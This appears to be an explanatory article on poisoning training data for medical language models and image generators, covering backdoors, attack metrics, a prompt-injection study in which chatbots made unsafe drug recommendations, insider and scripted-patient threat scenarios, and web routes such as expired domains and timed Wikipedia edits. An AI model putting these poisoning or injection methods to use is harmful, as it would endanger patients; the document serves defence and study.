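# Poisoned training data in medical language models and image generators

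## What poisoning is, and how medical generative models learn

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In medicine, the models at risk include language models, which answer patients' questions or draft clinical notes, and image generators, which produce synthetic scans that researchers share or use to train diagnostic software. Both learn from material that their makers mostly did not create: web text, patient records, scans, and people's ratings of a model's answers. Someone who can alter a small part of that material can change the model's output without access to the model itself.

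Poisoning violates training integrity, the condition that a model learned only from data and updates its makers intended, unaltered by an adversary. Training integrity is hard to check after training because it depends on the model's history. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that a compromised model can look just like a sound one under standard tests.

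### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. At each position the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next, and computes a loss:

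$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

Suppose the corpus contains the false sentence "this drug is safe in pregnancy", and after "this drug is" the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.01. The loss is about 4.6, compared with about 0.7 if the probability were 0.5. The software calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, whether or not the sentence is true. It makes all those changes at once, then goes on to the next batch of text.

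One such update has a faint effect, which Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model whose training data is public, and resumed pretraining with a few passages about invented people and places mixed in. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the invented fact jumped, then sank as training moved on to other text. Over ten exposures, 100 training steps apart, the jumps accumulated faster than they faded. Exact copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases but were also forgotten faster, so by the end of the measurement the two had about equal effects. This makes a corpus slightly harder to protect, because the usual deduplication software catches exact copies much more readily than paraphrases.

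Chang and colleagues also infer a threshold from their forgetting curves. If a fact appears too rarely, its trace fades completely between appearances, and the model never learns it however long training lasts. They extrapolated the threshold rather than observing it, and they expect it to vary by kind of fact, but it fits what other researchers find when they count exposures. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, planted invented facts in the pretraining text of a small model (360 million parameters), then tested it with four-choice questions. With no exposures, the model got 34% right, a little better than guessing. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000, at 96%. The exact counts probably do not carry over to a large commercial model, but the shape of the curve may well.

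Real corpora show the same pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of how often a fact appears in OLMo's training text and the model's chance of recalling it. This correlation could have other causes, since common facts may also be easier, but the planted-fact experiments vary exposure directly and get the same result. Repeated text changes the model's parameters, so an adversary can influence the model by adding repeated claims to its training data.

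Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as one hospital's discharge summaries. A common variety, instruction tuning, uses instructions paired with good responses. The loss and the updates work as before, but each example makes up a much larger share of the training data.

Most chat models then go through a stage of learning from human preference ratings, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a paper from OpenAI. People compare two answers, *A* and *B*, to the same question and mark the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices, typically through the formula

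$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If *A* scores 2 points above *B*, the formula predicts that people will prefer *A* about 88% of the time. Further training then shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. A dishonest rater therefore influences training by distorting the scoring rule with false choices, without writing any text for the model to copy. The distorted rule also affects answers to questions the rater never saw.

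### How an image generator learns

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks in which a generator learns to make data that a discriminator cannot tell from real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*). The discriminator *D* takes any image *x* and returns *D*(*x*), its estimate of the probability that *x* came from the training set. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

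$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. The left-hand average is over real training images and is high when the discriminator gives them probabilities near 1. The right-hand average is over generated images and is high when the discriminator gives them probabilities near 0. Training the discriminator raises *V*, and training the generator lowers it, which the generator can do only by producing images that the discriminator scores as real. In practice, the software alternates between one or more discriminator steps and one generator step.

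Goodfellow and colleagues also proved where this contest leads under ideal conditions. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where *p*<sub>data</sub> is the distribution of the training images and *p*<sub>g</sub> that of the generated ones. With that discriminator in place, *V* reaches its lowest value, −log 4, only when the two distributions are identical. The discriminator then returns ½ for every image, which is to say that it can do no better than toss a coin. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every round, and real GANs have neither.

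For poisoning, what matters is that *p*<sub>data</sub> describes the training set as it stands, adversary's contributions and all. If a fraction ε of the scans come from an adversary, then

$$p_{\text{data}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{poison}}$$

and a perfect generator reproduces that mixture, drawing the adversary's kind of image with frequency ε. So a better generator is no protection. (Real GANs can fare worse than the formula implies, because poison can upset the balance between the two networks and spoil the other images too.)

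Medical users usually want images of a specific kind, such as malignant skin lesions. Jin and Li (2023) explain in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* that a conditional GAN produces these by giving both networks a label, along with noise for the generator and an image for the discriminator. An adversary can therefore falsify the labels as well as the images.

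A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes a version that produced high-quality pictures. In this version, a fixed procedure adds a little noise to a training image 1,000 times, until nothing recognisable remains. The network learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and the loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the real noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise the network predicts. A diffusion model has no discriminator, but the training images still determine what the network learns to restore.

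Hospitals that cannot pool their scans for privacy reasons may train a model jointly through federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its data and shares only model updates. A central server sends out the current model, each hospital trains it further on its own patients' data, and the server averages the returned parameters before repeating the process. As Jin and Li point out, the server has no access to the scans, so it cannot check them for tampering, and averaging carries one hospital's corrupted update into the model they all share.

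### What an attacker wants, and how the poison looks

Attackers poison data for different reasons. Some want to make a model worse at everything. NIST, the US standards institute, listed this as "availability poisoning" in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It is the easiest kind to notice because it affects ordinary users and shows up in ordinary tests.

A model poisoned with a targeted falsehood performs normally except on one subject, where it gives the adversary's answer to anyone who asks. It might say, for example, that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy or that a certain vaccine causes a disease it does not cause. A reviewer can find the falsehood by asking about the right subject, but medicine has a great many subjects to check.

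A backdoor, which is harder to find, is a hidden behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, an image patch or a patient feature. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) examined 65 papers and described a shift from odd inserted words towards triggers based on a sentence's style, grammar or topic. A search for strange strings of characters will miss these triggers. When the trigger is a patient feature, nobody needs to insert anything once the model is in use, because the data of any patient with that feature will activate the backdoor.

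An adversary can pursue any of these aims with any of several forms of poison, and the form determines which checks on the data might work. The crudest form is a false label, such as "healthy" on a scan with a visible tumour. A radiologist who rereads a sample of the scans can catch that. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still has a correct label, so checking labels does not reveal it. For example, the adversary might change a few pixels in pneumonia X-rays and leave the label "pneumonia" in place.

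Fendley and colleagues note that researchers seldom test whether human readers would agree with the labels in a supposedly clean-label attack, because having people label the data again is expensive. Most assume that a change too small to notice leaves the label correct. This assumption is reasonable for pixels but much less reliable for language, where adding the word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

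False text, such as a fabricated article or a doctored clinical note, often has no label. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the words themselves, so a reviewer has to check the claims, which requires medical knowledge and takes far more time than checking a category.

Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the adversary interferes with the training procedure and supplies a finished but corrupted model. A hospital that downloads a model can be exposed to either attack. Both compromise the integrity of training, but only data poisoning leaves evidence in the dataset.

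### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a poisoning attack mainly by two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered inputs on which the model is right. An attacker who hopes to stay hidden wants both to be high.

The table gives invented results for two versions of a medical question-answering model, one clean and one with a backdoor. The attacker's preferred answer is wrong for all 200 triggered questions.

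| Test | Sound model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary questions: correct answers (clean accuracy) | 910 (91.0%) | 908 (90.8%) |
| 200 triggered questions: attacker's answer given (attack success rate) | 4 (2%) | 190 (95%) |

A buyer who runs only the ordinary questions sees a gap of 0.2 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score of 91% by about 0.9 points in either direction, so the buyer can't distinguish this gap from chance. Even if the trigger happened to appear in one of the 1,000 questions, the backdoor could lower the score by at most 0.1 points. A backdoor does its harm on inputs that contain the trigger, and clean accuracy is an average over inputs that hardly ever contain it.

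The sound model's 2% provides a baseline. Models make mistakes, and some of those mistakes happen to match what an attacker would want, so an attack success rate means little without the rate for an unpoisoned model on the same questions. The bigger practical problem is that computing the bottom row requires knowing the trigger, which a researcher who plants a backdoor knows but a hospital that buys a model usually does not.

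Both measures come from classification, where an answer is either right or wrong, so they need to be adapted for models that write paragraphs. Fendley and colleagues let an attack's success on a single output take any value between 0 and 1, for instance a score for how strongly the text leans the way the attacker wants. They replace clean accuracy with whatever measure of quality suits the task, which for a summary might be its overlap with a reference summary.

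### Attacks on a finished model

Poisoning happens before a model goes into use. Many other attacks come later and don't change the model's parameters, though news reports often group the two together. Goh and colleagues make the same distinction between threats to hospital language models. NIST's newer taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur, according to an OECD summary.

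The best known of the later attacks is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a trained model's input change its answer without changing the model. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested it on medical advice in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a study led from Asan Medical Center in Seoul. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient consults a chatbot, and ran each one three times with an injection and three times without on each of three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), for a total of 216 conversations.

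In half of the 216 conversations, software added hidden instructions to the patient's message at the third of six turns. Some instructions gently steered the model towards an unsuitable remedy, and others supplied fabricated studies or guidelines in favour of a dangerous one. By the next turn, the model had made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of these 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 controls. Press accounts mistakenly apply the 94.4% to all 216 conversations. Claude 3 Haiku avoided the unsafe recommendation in six of the injected conversations, and the other two models in none. In a smaller trial involving a pregnant patient and thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, larger models did little better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five.

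These were simulations with no clinician involved, and they assumed an attacker could already alter the patient's messages on their way to the model, as a malicious browser extension might. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently. But the difference between injected and control conversations is far too large to be due to chance.

The unsafe recommendation was still present two turns later in 75 of the 108 injected conversations (69.4%). Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) put persistence above 80% for all three models, but the paper's figure for Claude 3 Haiku is 38.9%. Even the 69.4% somewhat overstates the attack's effect, because in the opioid scenarios, 10 of 36 control conversations without an injection also contained mildly inappropriate recommendations by that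 point.

Lee and colleagues measured the persistence of prompt injection only within a conversation, and one would expect its effect to end there. A model's answer depends on its parameters and on the text it is given. Prompt injection adds hidden instructions to the text but leaves the parameters unchanged, so the instructions are gone when someone opens a new chat. Poisoning changes the parameters, which are the same for every user. The adversary's falsehood, or a backdoor that a trigger can activate, is therefore present in every consultation until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

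The distinction between prompt injection and poisoning can be unclear. If the hidden instructions are in a web page or shared document that the chatbot consults for many patients, they will reach all of those patients, although deleting the document stops this. Some developers also fine-tune their models on records of past conversations, and injected answers that get into those records unnoticed poison the training data.

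## Mapping where health-care training data can be altered

Anyone who must vouch for a medical model needs a map of its training data that shows, for each source, who can write to it, who checks what they write, and which model uses it. It is easiest to work backwards from the finished model, first listing its fine-tuning datasets, the human ratings, and any underlying pretrained model, then tracing each one to the people and devices that create the individual records.

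A hospital's first draft might look like this. A finished map would name departments, companies and user accounts.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who checks it | What it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and journals | Anyone with a website or forum account; authors of papers | Some moderators; journal editors and reviewers; the developer's filters | Pretraining of language models |
| Clinical notes | Doctors, nurses, therapists, students; AI scribes; patients, through what they tell staff | The clinician who signs the note | Fine-tuning of clinical language models |
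| Image archives | Radiology and pathology staff; software that assigns labels | The radiologist who reports the scan | Image generators and diagnostic software |
| Annotators | Hired raters, clinicians, sometimes users | Often nobody, if one person rates each item | Reward models and labelled datasets |
| Partner hospitals | Their staff, and whoever runs the training there | The partner itself, since the central server receives only updates | Federated models |
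| Vendors | The vendor's staff and its own suppliers | The vendor; the buyer's acceptance tests | Every model fine-tuned from the vendor's |

### Who can write to each source

More people can write to the web than to any other source of training data, and most of them are anonymous. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, says medical language models are susceptible to misinformation because they depend on unverified internet data. Developers do not always disclose what they trained on, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*, so buyers may be unable to fill in this row. An empty cell should stay on the map because it marks a source that nobody has vouched for.

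Clinical notes have known authors, but there are many of them. *Healthcare Worker Contact Networks and the Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Infections*, a 2013 study, describes a hospital with more than 17,000 terminals, where doctors and nurses update progress notes and therapists and consultants add their own. At another teaching hospital, just 112 students and doctors interacted with the record 6.2 million times in a year, according to *How are medical students using the Electronic Health Record (EHR)?* Those interactions include reading charts, so only some of them changed the record. AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, are another source of text, and they give patients a more direct way to affect what the record says.

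The map needs separate entries for a scan's image and its label. The label may come from a radiologist, a hired annotator, or software that extracts a diagnosis from the written report. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an adversary who edits only the labels needs no access to the images.

Human ratings may get very little checking. Rando and Tramèr (2023) note in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that, in a public set of preference ratings from the AI company Anthropic, the person who wrote each question also ranked the two answers. They suggest giving the two jobs to different people. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) identify user-submitted examples, which some developers train on, as another way for poisoned data to enter.

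The risk in the vendor row is easy to underestimate. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how developers commonly take training data from public repositories and ready-tuned models from third parties. Building in-house doesn't remove this risk, because a hospital that builds its own model usually starts from someone else's pretrained one.

### How well the checks work

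The people listed in the "who checks it" column look at the data, but they may not catch a planted falsehood. Hospital audit logs, for instance, record who opened or changed a patient's record and when. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (2022) describes their long use in investigating security breaches. An investigator can use a log to trace a suspicious note to its author, but not to show that the note is false.

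Expert readers can miss planted text too. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral candidates in medicine searched 200 medical texts for fakes. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of fakes found with the share of flagged texts that are fake, and equals 1 for a perfect search. The average score was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were fake. It fell to 0.087 when only two were, which is the score a reader would get by flagging 21 texts and catching one of the two fakes. The study was very small, and its fakes targeted retrieval (fetching documents when a question is asked) rather than training, but someone reviewing a training set faces much the same task.

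Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested a question close to whether a language model could do the checking in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, published in The Lancet Digital Health. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes how physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, such as cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus. The researchers also collected 140 health myths from public forums and used a set of simulated clinical cases. The plainest prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect.

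HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that models accepted the falsehood in 46.1% of plain prompts that placed it in a discharge note and 8.9% of those that took it from a forum. Accounts differ on the size of the study. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while The Lancet gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The study's design supports the larger prompt count. There were 158,000 plain prompts, each case also appeared in ten versions that used a rhetorical fallacy, and the researchers asked two questions about each version, according to Science-Based Medicine. That makes 158,000 × 11 × 2, or about 3.5 million prompts.

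Clinical wording probably makes models more likely to accept falsehoods, but comparing the discharge notes with the forum posts can't show how much, because they contained different claims. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* mistakenly describes the "exact same claim" failing in casual wording and succeeding in formal wording. Forum myths are often notorious, and the training data probably included rebuttals of them, whereas nobody has rebutted a falsehood that a physician has just made up. The popular explanation that models accept anything in clinical language also doesn't fit the simulated cases, which were clinical too but in which models accepted relatively few falsehoods.

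The study tested whether models accept falsehoods in their prompts. It did not test poisoning, since the models' parameters never changed. It is still relevant here because a developer who screens clinical notes with a language model should not assume that the screen works. The share of falsehoods accepted ranged from 10.6% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for the small Gemma-3-4B, and the models fine-tuned for medicine did worse than general ones. Newer models may do better. A summary that repeats a false recommendation can also end up as training data, much as injected chatbot answers can.

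### The insider with ordinary access

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail who could poison health-care data. It draws on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and constructs eight attack scenarios. The main threat it considers is an insider with routine access, such as a radiology technician, a pathology worker, a data analyst or a research coordinator. This person adds or edits records as part of the job and knows roughly what kind of model will learn from them, but cannot touch the model's code, the training servers or the deployed system.

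The technician is a weak attacker by the standards of computer security, but already has a valid password, and passwords and firewalls are designed to keep strangers out. Abtahi and colleagues consider motives including financial gain, sabotage and hostility towards a particular group of patients.

| Scenario | Who alters the data | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
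| Pneumonia detector misses cases in one demographic group | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model favours certain drugs | Insider who can submit feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Shared pathology model misclassifies rare cancers | One compromised hospital | More than a year | Medium |
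| Scripted patients feed false histories to AI scribes | A coordinated group of outsiders | More than a year, or never | Low |
| Organ-matching model favours certain centres or groups | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage model gives one group lower priority | Insider with access to past crisis records | More than a year | Low |
| Vendor's pretrained model carries a backdoor to its customers | A state, a competitor or a vendor insider | More than a year | Medium |

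The insider model doesn't cover every scenario. The scripted patients need no staff access, and the vendor scenario assumes someone who can interfere with the training process itself.

Abtahi and colleagues call these eight scenarios hypothetical, and none is a documented incident. Abtahi stressed in Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) that he was not suggesting such attacks are happening now. The team reserves "high" confidence for scenarios that health-care studies directly support, and gave that rating to none of the eight.

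### Whether a few hundred samples are enough

The paper's most quoted claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care model whatever the size of the dataset, typically with an attack success rate of at least 60%. If so, collecting more clean data would not dilute the poison. Abtahi and colleagues illustrate this with 50 hospitals that contribute 20,000 images each. An insider at one of them supplies 250 poisoned images:

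$$\frac{250}{50 \times 20{,}000} = \frac{250}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.025\%$$

They call such a small share invisible to statistical anomaly detection. For a check on the pooled images, that is close to true. A reviewer who draws 1,000 images at random from the million has only a 22% chance of drawing even one poisoned image, and would need about 12,000 images to raise the chance to 95%. But the same 250 images make up 1.25% of what that one hospital sent. A random 1,000 from its 20,000 would contain 12 or 13 of them on average, and would almost never contain none. So it pays to sample each contributor separately. (The reviewer must still recognise a poisoned image on sight, and in clean-label poisoning there may be nothing to recognise.)

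The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough to poison a model is less well supported than the arithmetic. Abtahi and colleagues back it with a table that gives ranges of sample counts and success rates for six kinds of health-care model. They say that the results come from laboratory conditions, and they list further studies in a supplement. Most of the studies cited in the table itself are not about medicine.

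The table cites Wan and colleagues for language models that write clinical documentation. They poisoned models trained to judge sentiment and detect toxic comments. They trained on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, so their 100 poisoned examples were roughly 2% of the total, 80 times the share in the hospital illustration. The row on federated training across hospitals cites the same paper, though the attack it describes doesn't involve federated training.

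The row on medical imaging gives 100 to 500 samples and cites a later version of *BadNets* (2017), which used handwritten digits and traffic signs. The 2017 version reports success in the digit experiment when altered images made up 10% of the training set, which is thousands of images in the standard 60,000-digit MNIST collection. The table also cites a 2018 paper for vision transformers, a kind of image model that did not appear until 2020.

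The row on clinical decision support lists 100 to 250 samples and cites Rando and Tramèr, who worked with general safety ratings. They misled the reward model by falsifying 0.5% of the ratings, or 212. But reliably affecting the finished chat model took around 5%, or more than 2,000 ratings, although fewer were enough when the attack targeted a single topic or training ran longer.

Abtahi and colleagues also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, in which Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) agree that a percentage is a poor measure of an attacker's budget. Their main finding, which is less helpful to the claim, is that small changes in the set-up made a large difference when they retested published attacks on image classifiers. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which is standard practice, cut the success rate of one attack from 92% to 51% and that of another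 from 88% to 19%.

Abtahi and colleagues reason that the number of poisoned samples would matter more than their share of the training set because a model usually goes through the set three to five times, so 250 samples give it 750 to 1,250 exposures to the poison. But the clean images are repeated just as often, so repetition alone can't explain why adding more of them would make no difference. Chang and colleagues also found that language models forget rare facts between appearances, which suggests that spacing matters at some point.

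The evidence is better for language models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A few hundred samples is therefore a sensible planning assumption for a language model, but closer to a guess for software that reads scans. The table has no row for GANs or diffusion models. Abtahi was more cautious in an interview with Karolinska Institutet, saying that 100 to 500 samples can be enough "in some settings".

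### Small datasets, rare conditions and late outcomes

Medical datasets are often so small that it hardly matters whether an attack's success depends on the number or the share of poisoned examples. In their drug-recommendation scenario, Abtahi and colleagues assume that a hospital adapts a language model with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which 100 to 200, or between 2% and 20%, are poisoned. Specialised imaging sets may contain only 10,000 images, so 250 poisoned images would be 2.5%. They suggest that this higher share helps the attacker escape statistical detection, which seems backwards, since a random sample would then tend to contain more poisoned examples. A small dataset does make the attacker's job easier, but it also makes it realistic for a hospital to check every record.

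Rare conditions create a similar problem inside very large datasets. Suppose a web corpus of a billion documents includes only 40 about a rare metabolic disorder. An adversary who added 40 false ones would have written half the documents on the subject. Accurate pages would far outnumber 40 false ones about diabetes. It is also hard to test what a model has learned about rare conditions, because few specialists can write the questions and few patients can supply cases. The map should therefore record the amount of material on each important topic as well as the total for each source.

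In many fields of medicine it takes a long time to learn that a model was wrong. Someone whose cancer is missed on a scan may feel well for another year. One missed cancer also doesn't show that a model was poisoned, because models that haven't been poisoned miss some too. Suppose a model normally misses 10% of cancers, and poisoning raises this to 30% in one group of patients. A hospital would need about 20 confirmed cancers in that group to have a good chance of distinguishing the higher rate from bad luck. At one a month, that would take more than a year and a half, plus the time it takes to discover the missed cancers.

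Abtahi and colleagues used this kind of reasoning, rather than any measurement, to estimate the detection delay of 6 to 12 months given in their paper's abstract. The results section gives 6 to 24 months, and the conclusion says delays are often 12 to 24 months or more. They had no known attack to time, and they describe their time frames as expert judgement with inherent uncertainty. A hospital would do better to make its own estimate for each model, based on how many relevant patients it sees and how soon it learns what happened to them.

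Poisoning would be especially hard to detect in transplant medicine because the United States performs about 40,000 transplants a year, survival takes years to measure, and it would be unethical to test a suspect model by letting it misallocate organs. Abtahi and colleagues point to a bias that arose without any adversary. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted for race, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until the adjustment was removed in 2022. A bias inside a model's parameters would be harder to see than the one in that formula, which was public.

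### Errors that look like known disparities

Diagnostic software often performs worse for some groups of patients even without an attack, for instance because the training data includes too few of them. This can make an attack harder to detect. If a model starts to miss pneumonia in young women, its owners may well suspect unrepresentative data before sabotage.

Kulkarni and colleagues tried such an attack on a classifier, not a generative model, that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. From a public collection of 26,684 images, they picked one group of patients at a time, by sex, age or both, and changed some of that group's training labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding". The share of pneumonia labels they changed ranged from 5% to 100%. They left the test labels unchanged and compared the classifier's miss rate in the targeted group with its overall miss rate.

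The damage was concentrated in the targeted group, with some spillover into similar groups. Each group's vulnerability score measures how steeply the gap in miss rates grew as more labels were changed. Patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group, with a score of 3.85, and those aged 40 to 60 were the least vulnerable, at 0.94.

The paper calls these attacks undetectable because overall performance holds up. This is possible when the targeted group is small. If a group accounts for 5% of pneumonia patients and its miss rate rises from 20% to 60%, the overall miss rate rises by only 2 percentage points. But overall performance can't hold up under a severe attack on all female patients, because they are too large a part of the total. Calculating a separate miss rate for each group would expose even an attack on a small group, and Kulkarni and colleagues themselves recommend that kind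 of analysis.

However, a test can reveal bias against a group only if the test data include that group. When the researchers tried their poisoned networks on two outside collections of X-rays, the bias against most groups carried over. The bias against patients under 20 seemed to vanish because those collections contained no children, so a hospital that validated the network on either one would not have detected that bias.

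Breaking results down by group shows that something is wrong but not why. To tell poisoning from ordinary bias, investigators have to go back to the records. They can check whether the suspect labels came from one account, site or period, and have a clinician reread those scans. Ordinary bias is less likely to come from a single person, so a map that names accounts is most useful at this stage.

### Scripted patients and privacy rules

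Training data could be poisoned even if all the staff were honest. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario they call the "Medical Scribe Sybil Attack" (a Sybil attack uses many false identities), in which an adversary recruits 200 to 500 people to book real appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months. Each person gives a rehearsed medical history, which an AI scribe records accurately. The clinician signs the note in good faith, and the health system later trains its models on the accumulated notes. At $100 to $400 a person, recruitment would cost $20,000 to $200,000.

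Nothing in the audit log would look odd, since every login was legitimate. Checking diagnoses against outcomes might not help either. If a healthy person describes heart symptoms and is found to have no heart disease, the resulting note contains a false history but a correct diagnosis. This makes the attack a form of clean-label poisoning.

Still, this is among the most speculative of the eight scenarios. The authors rate their confidence in it as low and say that it has no precedent. The plan requires hundreds of people to keep a secret for more than a year. It also assumes that their visits, less than 0.1% of the data, would shift the model. Nobody has tested this with clinical notes.

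Detecting such a campaign would require comparing records across patients, for instance to find unrelated people with oddly similar stories. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law hinders this. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets hospitals use records for operations or research under certain conditions, which may include ethics approval, removal of identifying details and data-use agreements. In the European Union, the GDPR gives health data special protection and restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to the paper, most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. Laws against discrimination also make hospitals wary of marking patients as suspicious.

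The abstract and introduction describe this as close to a legal bar, but the detailed discussion is milder. Both laws allow some processing for security or health-care operations, and Abtahi and colleagues conclude that the difficulties are "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". They add that this is their interpretation, not legal advice. A hospital can also reduce the difficulties by choosing its checks carefully. Leaving a doubtful note out of a training set is arguably not a decision about the patient's care, and a search for near-identical histories can run on notes without names.

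Poisoned data is harder to detect across partner hospitals that use federated learning. They don't pool their records, so no one can notice when similar stories turn up at six different sites. The partners would have to agree in advance on what they may compare and who may compare it. If they wait until the shared model produces errors, they will be negotiating access to patient records while the model is still in use.

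## Choosing pretraining text and keeping planted falsehoods out

Unlike hospital records, whose writers the hospital can name, pretraining text comes mostly from strangers, and there is far too much of it for anyone to read. The corpus builder, who selects and cleans this text, needs to know how a planted medical falsehood gets in and which of the usual filters would stop it.

### Open web pages and expired domains

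The simplest way to plant a falsehood in pretraining text is to publish it on a web page. Many language models are trained on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages dating back to 2007, and anyone can put up a page for its software to collect. But the software may miss the page, or a developer's filters may discard it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two more dependable routes, one of which uses expired domains. Many of the large image collections used to train image generators are lists of web addresses with captions, because copyright, privacy or storage costs prevent the maintainers from distributing the pictures. Users have to download the pictures from the listed addresses. When a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, somebody else can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address.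 Everyone who downloads the collection after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

Carlini and colleagues checked ten collections and calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each by spending $60 a year on expired domains. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed. Older collections had more expired domains, but $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it was released. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting image addresses, and some of the domains had already lapsed.

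The researchers bought a few of these domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already poisoned data this way and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller who was using it to show advertisements.

For text, buying a domain can't change an old crawl, because Common Crawl stores the text of each page. The buyer can still publish new pages for the next crawl, perhaps at the former web address of a clinic or patient charity, which a filter may accept as a reliable source.

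### Edits timed for a snapshot

The other route is through sites that anyone can edit, above all Wikipedia. Its editors undo most vandalism quickly, often within five minutes. But developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month for its English edition. If an article contains a falsehood when the software copies it, the falsehood stays in that snapshot even if an editor corrects the live article minutes later.

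Carlini and colleagues found that the software that makes Wikipedia snapshots copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Accounting for that uncertainty and for how quickly editors revert malicious changes, they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into an English snapshot. An attacker trying to alter the article on one drug would have about a 1 in 15 chance per attempt. Of 35 other languages they analyzed, 22 were easier to poison than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

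The researchers point out that bans and limits on rapid editing would stop anyone from altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia. These measures offer little protection in medicine, where an adversary may want to change only a handful of articles. The estimate is also based only on edits that someone eventually reverted. A plausible change to a dose in a rarely read article may go unnoticed for years, in which case the adversary doesn't need to time it.

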